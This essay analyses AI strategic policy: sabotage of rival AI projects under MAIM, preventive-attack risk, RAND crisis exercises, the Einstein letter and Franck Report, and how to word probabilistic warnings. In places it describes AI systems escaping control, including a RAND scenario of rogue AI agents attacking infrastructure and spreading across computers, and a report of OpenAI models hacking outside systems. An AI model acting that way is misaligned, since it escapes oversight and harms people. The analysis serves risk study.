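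Later attacks would also have to hit more targets. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and attacking a few large sites would then no longer be enough. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent the strike altogether. A rival that doubts it can keep up therefore has a reason to attack early, when its evidence is weakest.

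Hendrycks and colleagues expect some cyberattacks to bring "minimal diplomatic fallout", because the target might never identify the attacker or even notice the attack. Israel's sabotage of Iran's nuclear program in 2020 and 2021 is a reason not to rely on this, since Iran responded each time by enriching uranium further or hiding more of its work. Missile strikes would be far more dangerous, because the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues also include chip factories among the possible targets of covert sabotage. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an attack on a rival's AI could damage a third country and perhaps start a war over Taiwan.

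### Whether the threat would restrain anyone

The appeal of MAIM is that nobody would have to carry out the attack if everyone expected it. A threat works this way only if the target knows what will provoke an attack, expects the other side to notice and respond, and believes that stopping will spare it. According to Rendall and colleagues, researchers disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI project. They cite *Refining MAIM* (2025) by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Abecassis set out changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

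Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments agree on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities, keep chips from terrorists and pariah states, and promise not to fortify their projects. Inspectors, possibly AI systems that report only whether a site complies, would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. These proposals conflict with the idea that covert sabotage is attractive because the target may not notice it. A government that never finds out why its model failed learns nothing about its rival's resolve, and its engineers may start a larger training run.

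A simple game can illustrate how likely sabotage must be to deter a side from racing alone. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how advocates of a race see the choice. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. The paper uses these numbers only to rank the outcomes, and it rejects this picture of the choice. Suppose, though, that sabotage would cut a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 1. Racing alone then has a lower expected payoff than mutual restraint if the chance of sabotage is above one in three, so the threat need not be certain.

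But a government that believes its rival is already racing in secret gets 0 by holding back. If it races too, it gets 2 unless sabotage stops it, and even then it may do no worse than 0. It therefore has nothing to lose by racing, however likely sabotage is. In this example, mutual restraint depends on each side believing that the other has not already started. Threats do little to create that belief, but inspections might.

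Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a game of this kind to include misuse and misaligned AI, which does not act as its makers intended, and finds that these shared risks could also create conditions for cooperation. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if both are true, rivals have every reason to fight rather than lose. A country planning its own crash programme should therefore count the risk of being attacked among the programme's second-order effects.

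Mazarr fears that MAIM would make war more likely, because each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and might attack over a misunderstanding. He thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, since nuclear deterrence relied on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM relies on each side's readiness to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that wrecking a training run is nothing like launching a nuclear strike. That reply is convincing for milder forms of sabotage, but much less so for missile strikes on data centres in a nuclear power's territory.

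### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when the race might lead to war. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025):

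- how the balance of power is expected to shift;
- how effective the possible kinds of attack would be;
- what those attacks would cost;
- how far leaders think that a war with the rival, or extreme demands from it, will come anyway.

In the decision rule, r is the effectiveness of an attack and C plus S is its cost. The other two variables affect p and L, the probability and size of the disaster. Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect change to be fast and the first country's lead to last.

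They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A plausible explanation is that a country that already has AGI knows what it can do, may have new ways to attack, and faces a weaker opponent. A country trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a stronger rival based on a forecast. The United States had a similar opportunity when it alone had the atomic bomb, but it did not attack to keep its monopoly.

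If this is right, MAIM focuses on the less likely attacker. It is meant to let countries that are behind restrain the leader, but the leader may have more reason to strike. American advisers should therefore consider what their own government might be tempted to do after a breakthrough.

However, "low" is imprecise, and even a 2% chance of war between nuclear powers would matter. The estimate also covers only war, and covert sabotage could be much more common. A version of the paper titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* applies the comparison to preventive attacks in general and again finds that they are more likely to come from a state defending a monopoly.

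### RAND's crisis exercises

Since early 2025, RAND researchers have asked officials and analysts to play a president's advisers in imaginary AI crises. RAND says it has run hundreds of these simulations. A typical one lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen players, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. The players discuss a crisis, learn how it has developed, and recommend a response for the president.

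*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise run four times with 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former government officials. The players first hear that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control launched the attack and are spreading through the world's computers.

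The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they called the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action near Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to shut down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. Fear of more attacks also pushed players towards aggressive and preventive action, even when it would be disruptive.

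MAIM could make this confusion worse. If governments routinely sabotage one another's AI, a model that fails or escapes by accident will look like the work of a foreign government. The players wanted to have a private channel for discussing rogue AI with China before any crisis, which would help with both problems.

Once the players knew that a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They knew that emergency measures would harm the economy and society but could not say how much, and asked for analysis of the secondary effects. In two runs they discussed how the public might react, including the danger that citizens would destroy machines the country needed. They also worried that other governments would exploit the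 crisis.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a second exercise, run six times, that comes closer to a decision about preventive action. Players learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, and later that an American company said it had reached AGI and wanted government support. They often recommended investment and looser energy rules to speed up American work on AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed normal government procedures. They also considered more seriously measures that could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI safety preferred an understanding with China, even if the United States gave up some of its lead.

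RAND did not design the exercises to measure how often presidents would attack. The players had no real power, facilitators chose the story, and most players in the first exercise were analysts rather than officials. But the pattern fits Burdette and Demelash's account, in which the pressure to attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about the first country's advantage. It also suggests that the advisers who favour drastic action would be the most drawn to bypassing normal procedures, which is when side effects are easiest to miss.

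*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a third exercise, in which 119 people took part in ten runs about an AI-generated virus that escapes and causes a pandemic. Together, the three exercises cover loss of control, competition and misuse, but none begins with the United States having sabotaged a rival's project. An exercise that started there would make players work out China's reply, and would be the most useful for judging MAIM.

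### Enforcing a ban by force

Other writers want an international ban on superintelligence and favour using force against a state that broke it. In *Time* magazine in 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He said governments should be willing to destroy by airstrike a data centre that violated the halt, and to accept some risk of nuclear war.

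Much of the disagreement with Yudkowsky is about probability rather than values. He thinks that building superintelligence with anything like current methods will almost certainly kill everyone. Suppose the chance of that is 90% and an enforcement strike would cut it by 30%, to 63%. The strike would be worth making if it added less than 27 percentage points to the chance of an equally bad disaster. The limit would be higher for nuclear war, which is probably less bad than extinction. If the chance of extinction is only 5%, the limit for an equally bad disaster falls to 1.5 points. Someone who is unsure of the probability should therefore not adopt Yudkowsky's conclusion.

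Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because states could not verify that others were complying. They expect governments to break any AI treaty not backed by the threat of force. A treaty enforced by its members would still have some advantages over MAIM. Its members would agree in advance on what is forbidden and could compare evidence before attacking, which should reduce false alarms and the danger that the most alarmed government decides for everyone. World opinion might also accept such a treaty more readily, as Robert Johnson suggested during the debate over China's bomb.

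The treaty would still have to restrain the nuclear powers, the states most able to break it. Bombing a data centre in a small country would be feasible, but bombing one in China or the United States would carry much the same risks as MAIM. Verification is also harder than for nuclear weapons because, as Clark notes in his newsletter, the main equipment for AI research is the computer, which is everywhere. As methods improve, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites, and enforcers might have to strike more often. If each strike had a 1% chance of starting a major war and the ban needed one strike a year, the chance of such a war over twenty years would be 18%.

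### Resilience and mutual restraint

Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so he adds better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. Countries would disperse, hide and defend their data centres, and prepare their infrastructure for attacks by criminals or runaway AI. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, similarly want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever the pace of progress, rather than on winning the race or slowing it (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026).

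Resilience lowers r, which makes a preventive attack less worthwhile, so Burdette and Demelash advise building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want governments to agree not to fortify their largest projects, because even rumours of fortification could persuade a rival that it must act soon.

Which side is right depends on the main danger. Well-protected data centres are safer if the main danger is a war started by mistake. But if it is a project that its makers cannot control, protection could be disastrous, since outsiders would have no way to stop it. Mazarr's plan relies on progress being slow enough to leave time for other remedies. Countries could reduce the conflict between the two aims by protecting sites against attack while building shared off-switches into them, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention but do not develop. Rendall and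 colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if agreements to restrict AI fail, because it would help whichever country builds superintelligence first.

### What the proposals leave out

An adviser judging MAIM as a policy has to weigh the races it would prevent against the attacks it would cause by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threat cuts the chance of an AI disaster over ten years from 10% to 7%. Suppose also that each year brings a 1% chance of a false alarm that leads to an attack, and that one such attack in five ends in nuclear war. The chance of a nuclear war started by mistake would be about 1.9% over the ten years. That is less than the three-point cut in the chance of an AI disaster, so the threat would be worth making if the two disasters were equally bad. If the yearly chance of such a false alarm were 2%, the chance of nuclear war would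 be about 3.7%, and the threat would not be worth making. Nobody has published estimates that would show which case is closer to reality.

The table shows how far the chapter on MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* covers the likely second-order effects and what an adviser would still need to know.

| Second-order effect | Does the chapter deal with it? | Missing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage escalates into war | Yes: an agreed ladder and remote data centres | The chance that each step leads to the next |
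| A government attacks a harmless project | Yes: inspections | The rate of false alarms |
| The target hides or disperses its work | Partly: promises not to fortify | How fast a dispersed project could catch up |
| The target becomes more determined | No | The change in its resolve |
| The target neglects safety to finish before the next attack | No | How much this adds to the risk of losing control |
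| Other countries copy the attacks | No | How many later attacks would follow |

Hendrycks and colleagues clearly foresaw escalation and thought about how to limit it. That answers the first of the four questions and part of the third, whether anyone planned for the effect. No government has adopted the policy, so nobody can say whether leaders would believe a warning about its side effects. Nobody can check whether its supporters have judged the likelihood and size of those effects correctly either, because they have given no figures.

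After the raid on Osirak, Iraq became more determined and other attacks had a precedent, which are two of the effects that the chapter omits. A rushed and secret AI project could be worse than a rushed and secret centrifuge plant, because an AI, unlike a centrifuge, could escape its operators' control. An adviser should ask anyone proposing to sabotage a rival's AI what the rival's engineers would do the following month, and whether the project would then be safer or more dangerous.

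## Deciding whether and whom to warn

An adviser who believes a technology could kill millions has to decide whether to tell a government. The government may reduce the risk, but it may also learn how powerful the technology is and decide to build it first, or to attack whoever is closest to having it. Fear of a Soviet bomb led Bertrand Russell to propose an ultimatum to the Soviet Union and John von Neumann to advise striking it. Scientists gave the American government two warnings about the atomic bomb. President Roosevelt acted on the first, and the second may never have reached even the secretary of war.

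### Einstein's letter

In 1939, soon after scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would use it to make a bomb. He thought he lacked the connections to get the American government's attention, so he asked Albert Einstein for help. According to EBSCO's *Albert Einstein's Letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt*, Einstein first wrote to the Belgian ambassador in Washington, whom he knew. When nothing came of it, the two men turned to President Franklin Roosevelt.

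In their letter, dated 2 August 1939 and reprinted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein wrote that physicists would almost certainly achieve a nuclear chain reaction soon. He thought it only "conceivable" that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs, which might be too heavy for aircraft. He gave two facts about Germany: it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and find money to speed up their work. He did not suggest trying to learn more about what Germany was doing.

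The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee and provided $6,000 for research (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The United States began a full industrial effort two years later, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

Historians disagree about how much the letter contributed to the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has "no doubt" that it was vital. But Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that much would have changed without it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and by early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but a long way off. The push to build one came from Britain, where a similar group, the MAUD Committee, had found that it would be much easier than the Americans thought. Its emissary, the physicist Mark Oliphant, persuaded the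 American science administrator Vannevar Bush, who took over the work in late 1941. The tiny budget and slow progress of the first two years fit Wellerstein's account better. He also points out that the American government had a motive to play up Einstein's part after the war, since the support of a famous pacifist made the bomb easier to justify.

The German programme that Einstein feared barely existed. Alsos, the US Army unit that went to look for it, found no trace of even a preliminary stage of bomb development. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Germany never began trying to build a bomb. Its uranium scientists had about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket, and never understood how an atomic bomb would work. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, they had told the army that a bomb was possible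 in principle but would need enormous resources and could not be built soon, and the army kept the work at laboratory scale. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, who led the project, expressed the same scepticism to a military delegation. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the idea of a German bomb to that meeting. The historian Mark Walker disputes how hard the scientists tried, but agrees that Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

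The American and German governments seem to have responded more to whether an atomic bomb looked practical than to how dangerous it would be. The Americans spent little while they thought a bomb was far off, and a great deal once the British told them it was not. The Germans heard that a bomb would be slow and expensive to build, and they built rockets instead. A warning about a new weapon nearly always tells a government that someone could build it, and governments may act on that part of the warning.

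Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger," but he was judging in hindsight. Popp and colleagues think that an aggressive German project begun by about mid-1940 would have had a small chance of producing a few plutonium bombs by 1944, and even a small chance of a nuclear-armed Hitler justified alarm in 1939. The problem was the letter's recommendation. An American bomb might have deterred Germany from using one, but it did nothing to stop Germany from getting one. The project also outlived its purpose. The Americans kept building after Alsos reported in late 1944 that the Germans had not got far, and by 1945 Szilard feared the American bomb instead.

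### The Franck Report

On 11 June 1945 Szilard and six other scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a second warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without notice. The scientists thought the United States could not protect its lead by buying up the world's uranium or by secrecy, since Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Unless countries agreed on international control, they expected the arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

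Franck and colleagues also proposed that the United States show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and then negotiate controls, such as rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound of it. For readers who thought control was hopeless, they advised putting off even a demonstration, because other countries would then "come into the race only reluctantly", without knowing for certain that the bomb worked. They made an exception if secrets were likely to leak anyway, or if Congress and the public would not pay for further work on a weapon they had never seen.

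The Franck Report forecast the arms race well. Its 1945 prediction of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb was closer to the actual test date, August 1949, than the CIA's prediction a month before the test. Other parts of the forecast were less accurate. Franck and his colleagues thought the race was likely to lead to war, and that a country might find a surprise nuclear attack overwhelmingly tempting even against a stronger rival. No such attack has happened. They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist. Japan surrendered within days of the second one, though the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it, and historians still argue over which mattered more.

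On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, recommended using it as soon as possible and without notice. The Franck group's warning came after that. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the group's chairman, James Franck, took its report to Washington to give to Secretary of War Henry Stimson. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was away, so Franck left it with an assistant. The physicist Arthur Compton added a cover note complaining that the group had ignored the lives the bomb would save. He also argued that the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like unless the bomb was used in this one. Nobody knows whether Stimson read any of it.

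Compton was also one of four scientists whom the Interim Committee had asked for advice. In Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the four wrote that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. The Interim Committee agreed with them on 21 June, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Szilard then organised a petition, which 69 people signed in Chicago, but it never reached President Truman. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the Franck Report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

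The public first read the Franck Report in May 1946, after censors had cut several sentences that contained no technical secrets. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, shows that some were purely political. As best he could later make out, one expressed the fear that using the bomb without warning would make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

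### Attention hazards and Clark's dilemma

Franck's group worried that a demonstration would show rivals the bomb worked. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) generalises this worry. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. One kind is an attention hazard, in which merely pointing to a powerful idea increases the risk, even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless possible methods, and an expert who names the most dangerous one shortens the search. The better a country's experts are at identifying its worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

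"Anyone could have looked it up" is therefore a poor defence for publicising a danger. But hiding an idea can draw attention to it, because an adversary who discovers the secrecy may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. His paper lists the ways information can do harm but does not weigh them against its benefits, so it is not an argument for secrecy.

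A government can misuse a warning without being malicious. In October 2025 Clark described this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. They could fully inform policymakers about how powerful AI may become, or they could mostly avoid the subject and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. He thought most people would find it crazy to keep leaders in the dark, but he did not consider the case for informing them "ironclad", because Burdette and Demelash had found that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AI to be decisive. He left the dilemma unresolved. In the same newsletter, though, he praised a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligence for making its case clearly, and wrote that people should say what they think.

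Whether a warning helps depends on how likely it makes each response and how much each response changes the risk. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% if the government does nothing, 5% if it takes careful precautions and 15% if it races. A warning that leads to precautions 20% of the time and to a race 30% of the time raises the chance of disaster to 10.5%. If the adviser can swap those two probabilities, the chance falls to 9.5%. If racing would raise the chance of disaster to 25%, precautions would have to be more than three times as likely as a race for the warning to reduce the risk.

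Clark's dilemma is hardest when a warning emphasizes the power that superintelligence would bring. Policymakers who believe that the first country to build it will rule the others have a reason to race or attack. Winning the race seems pointless to those who believe that nobody could control superintelligence, and RAND's more safety-minded players preferred an understanding with China. But fear of losing control can also lead people to call for force, as it did Eliezer Yudkowsky.

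### Candour against restraint

One argument for candour rests on consent. Franck's group called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware, and thought this knowledge gave them a duty to speak. People who may die because of a decision have a claim to know that someone is making it. A private letter to a president does not satisfy that claim, and most Americans first heard of the atomic bomb after one had destroyed Hiroshima. But a public warning can also lead to an attack on foreigners who had no say either.

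Candour should also lead to better decisions, because a government cannot prepare for a danger or negotiate over it without knowing about it. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior American national security figures, several of whom wanted to work more closely with AI companies. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. If careful experts keep quiet, decision-makers are left with claims like these. Experts might keep quiet because, as Bostrom argues, serious researchers avoid subjects that attract crackpots for fear of looking like one.

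Shanahan's complaint is believable even though OpenAI gains when officials listen to AI companies. It is less clear that better information leads to better decisions. Trump attacked Iran despite accurate warnings about the Strait of Hormuz. Another of OpenAI's interviewees thought that officials lacked "visceral belief" in what AI could do, rather than information. If so, a briefing will often have little effect, and both those who hope warnings will prompt precautions and those who fear they will start a race overrate them. Officials may come to believe later, through direct experience of the technology, at a time their advisers can't choose.

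Defenders of candour also argue that the government will get the news anyway. Wellerstein quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who thought that if Germany had kept the discovery of fission secret, the Americans would have made it themselves within weeks. But if the news will arrive anyway, that reduces the good a warning can do as much as the harm. If the government has an 80% chance of hearing the same thing from someone else in time, the warner is responsible for only a fifth of whatever follows, good or bad. Timing can also matter a great deal. Wellerstein thinks that without the British push the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945, and by then Germany had already surrendered.

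The best argument for restraint is that an adviser who stays silent can still speak later, but a warning cannot be taken back. Einstein's regret came too late to matter. But the Franck Report also came too late, ten days after the committee had made its recommendation, so an adviser who waits may miss a deadline they don't know about. Silence is also hard to maintain when several experts know of the danger, and because of the unilateralist's curse, the one who breaks it is likely to be the most alarmed and perhaps the least careful.

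On balance the arguments favour being open about a danger and how uncertain it is, but cautious about sharing methods and weak points. A president can understand a risk without technical instructions, and an enemy gains less from hearing that a weapon might be possible than from learning how to build it. This distinction does not always hold. In 1941, the news alone that an atomic bomb was practical set off the American effort to build one.

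### After the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord created no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

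Trump also said at the signing ceremony that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This is close to the belief that Burdette and Demelash associate with preventive attack, although he may have meant business as much as war. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, had already linked the hope of a permanent advantage to calls for an AI "Manhattan Project" and for military pre-emption. In the week of the accord, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

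Advisers who stay silent can therefore no longer keep the American government from knowing that advanced AI may be powerful. They could still withhold some details that might prompt an attack, such as which of a rival's sites would be hardest to replace, or a confident guess at the date after which it would be too late to act. But an adviser who says nothing now mainly withholds the warnings that the winner of the AI race might lose control of what it built and that an attack might make the rival more determined. The president has publicly embraced the idea that advanced AI may be powerful but has shown much less interest in these warnings.

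### Whom to tell

A private briefing lets an adviser discuss secrets, admit doubts and give a leader room to change course without embarrassment. But it depends on the people who control access to the leader. Einstein's letter took ten weeks to reach Roosevelt even though a friend of the president carried it, and a dishonest aide kept Franck from reaching Stimson. Companies have the same problem. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even when a private warning gets through, it informs the people with the power to race but not those who might object.

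Aides cannot block a public statement, and it also reaches voters and legislators. In 2026 Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the development of AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and that "negative forces" were exaggerating the risks, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. He already held that view, but the essay gave him an occasion to commit himself to it in public. The accord followed, but Basu presents it as a response to a run of AI safety failures, so it is hard to credit the essay. A public statement also reaches rival governments, which may take an American expert's description of a decisive weapon as a description of American plans.

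Warning allies or an international body first lets other governments check the claim, and a rival that hears it early has less reason to suspect a plot. Compton's panel favoured using the bomb but advised first telling the Soviet Union, France and China about it and inviting their suggestions for cooperation. The Interim Committee reduced this to having Truman mention a new weapon at the Potsdam conference. He did so in a passing remark to Stalin, who already knew of the project from his spies. The MAUD Committee's warning was the best received between allies, and it sped up the bomb's development.

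A scientist or official may also not be free to choose this route. The first page of the Franck Report carried a notice that showing it to an unauthorised person was a crime. And the route needs a government willing to listen to others. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned the idea down within days of signing the accord, despite progress at a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping.

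The remaining choice is to give a warning only together with a remedy. A frightened leader will look for something to do, and the adviser can at least offer a good option. Franck's group did this and still failed, partly because they were late and partly because their remedy required trusting the Soviet Union during a war. Attaching a remedy can also do harm. Einstein's letter recommended more research and more uranium, and Russell coupled his warnings about the Soviet bomb with a threat of war. The adviser should ask what the government would do if it took the advice literally, and what its rival would do next.

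Some dangers have no good remedy when the adviser first sees them, and finding one may take years. The adviser can still ask for steps that would be useful whether or not the danger is real and that a rival would not mistake for the start of a race, such as better intelligence or a private channel for talks. Talks with Hitler's government were not a serious option in the autumn of 1939, but Einstein could have asked Roosevelt to find out what German physicists were doing as well as to fund American ones.

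## Writing the warning

A leader can misread a warning that arrives in time. In early February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the chiefs agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. In writing they called this "a fair chance". General David Gray, who drafted the report, thought readers would take the phrase to mean "not too good", but President Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

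Gray recalled this long after the landing failed, so hindsight may have influenced his memory. But the chiefs' report, reproduced in the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, supports his account of their doubts. The phrase "a fair chance of ultimate success" comes in the last of seventeen conclusions. Earlier, the chiefs wrote that the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless many Cubans rebelled or more troops followed. They thought the exiles' supply plans would fail against even moderate resistance, and they knew the exiles' fighting ability only from second-hand and third-hand reports. Kennedy would have had to combine all this himself to arrive at a figure near 30%.

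The chiefs were also assessing a landing near Trinidad. When Kennedy discussed their report on 8 February, he concentrated on what the exiles would do if the landing failed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*. Moving the landing to the Bay of Pigs removed the exiles' escape route to the mountains, so the phrase and the fallback no longer fitted the plan he approved. An adviser has to estimate a probability again when the plan it applies to changes.

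### Words for probability

Sherman Kent had run into the same problem ten years earlier. In March 1951 his office estimated that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds he had in mind, and was startled when Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, a difference they had not noticed when they agreed on the wording.

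Kent and a colleague matched five phrases to five ranges of odds. He wanted analysts to keep "possible" for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to write "distinctly possible" or "just possible". Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a false precision and argued that many readers would not notice the distinctions. Kent admitted the second point. He gave up on an official vocabulary, but American and British intelligence services have since adopted scales much like his. The table shows the term each scale uses for the same chance. The American terms come from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) and the British ones from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

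| Chance | Kent's table | American scale | British scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Almost certainly not | Almost no chance | Remote chance |
| 15% | No term | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 30% | Probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 42% | Chances about even | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |
| 70% | Probable | Likely | Likely |
| 90% | Almost certain | Very likely | Highly likely |

Two allies who share a report could therefore read a 42% chance differently. The scales are least useful for low probabilities, where catastrophic risks usually lie. In the running example, an attack stops being worthwhile once it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an equally large disaster. "Almost no chance" covers 1% to 5%, and "remote chance" covers anything from just above zero to about 5%, so a leader can't tell from either phrase whether the attack exceeds that limit.

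Printing a scale does not ensure that readers use it. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, by the psychologist David Wark, reports a survey of intelligence professionals, who generally agreed about "probable" and its near equivalents but often disagreed about other terms. Official definitions can also clash with ordinary usage. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built vocabularies from evidence of how people interpret the words. Readers understood these better than the American, British and climate-science scales then in use.

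One remedy is to state probabilities as percentages. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried this in two of its main report series in January 1976, according to a CIA article, but by 2015 its guidance did not condone percentages. The British government prefers words, because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data and a figure such as 55% might look too precise.

The extra precision does contain information, though. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's tournament and rounded them to match the categories that intelligence services use. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and not only for extreme probabilities or short time spans. The tournament did not include questions about rare disasters, so the result does not prove that anyone can tell a 1% chance of nuclear war from a 3% chance, but a brief loses nothing by giving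 both a phrase and a figure.

### Whether numbers change decisions

Critics fear that stating odds as numbers makes guesses look scientific and so makes leaders bolder. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, mostly American military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In the first experiment, participants read fictional proposals, such as a hostage rescue, with the odds given in words or in percentages. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting.

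People were generally more cautious when they read probabilities as numbers instead of words. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the rescue was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The online participants also became less willing to act, but support for acting hardly changed in the other group of officials. One possible reason for the caution is that people who like a plan take "likely" to mean more than 65%, the figure the researchers used to replace it. More caution is not always better, and nobody in the experiment was responsible for real hostages.

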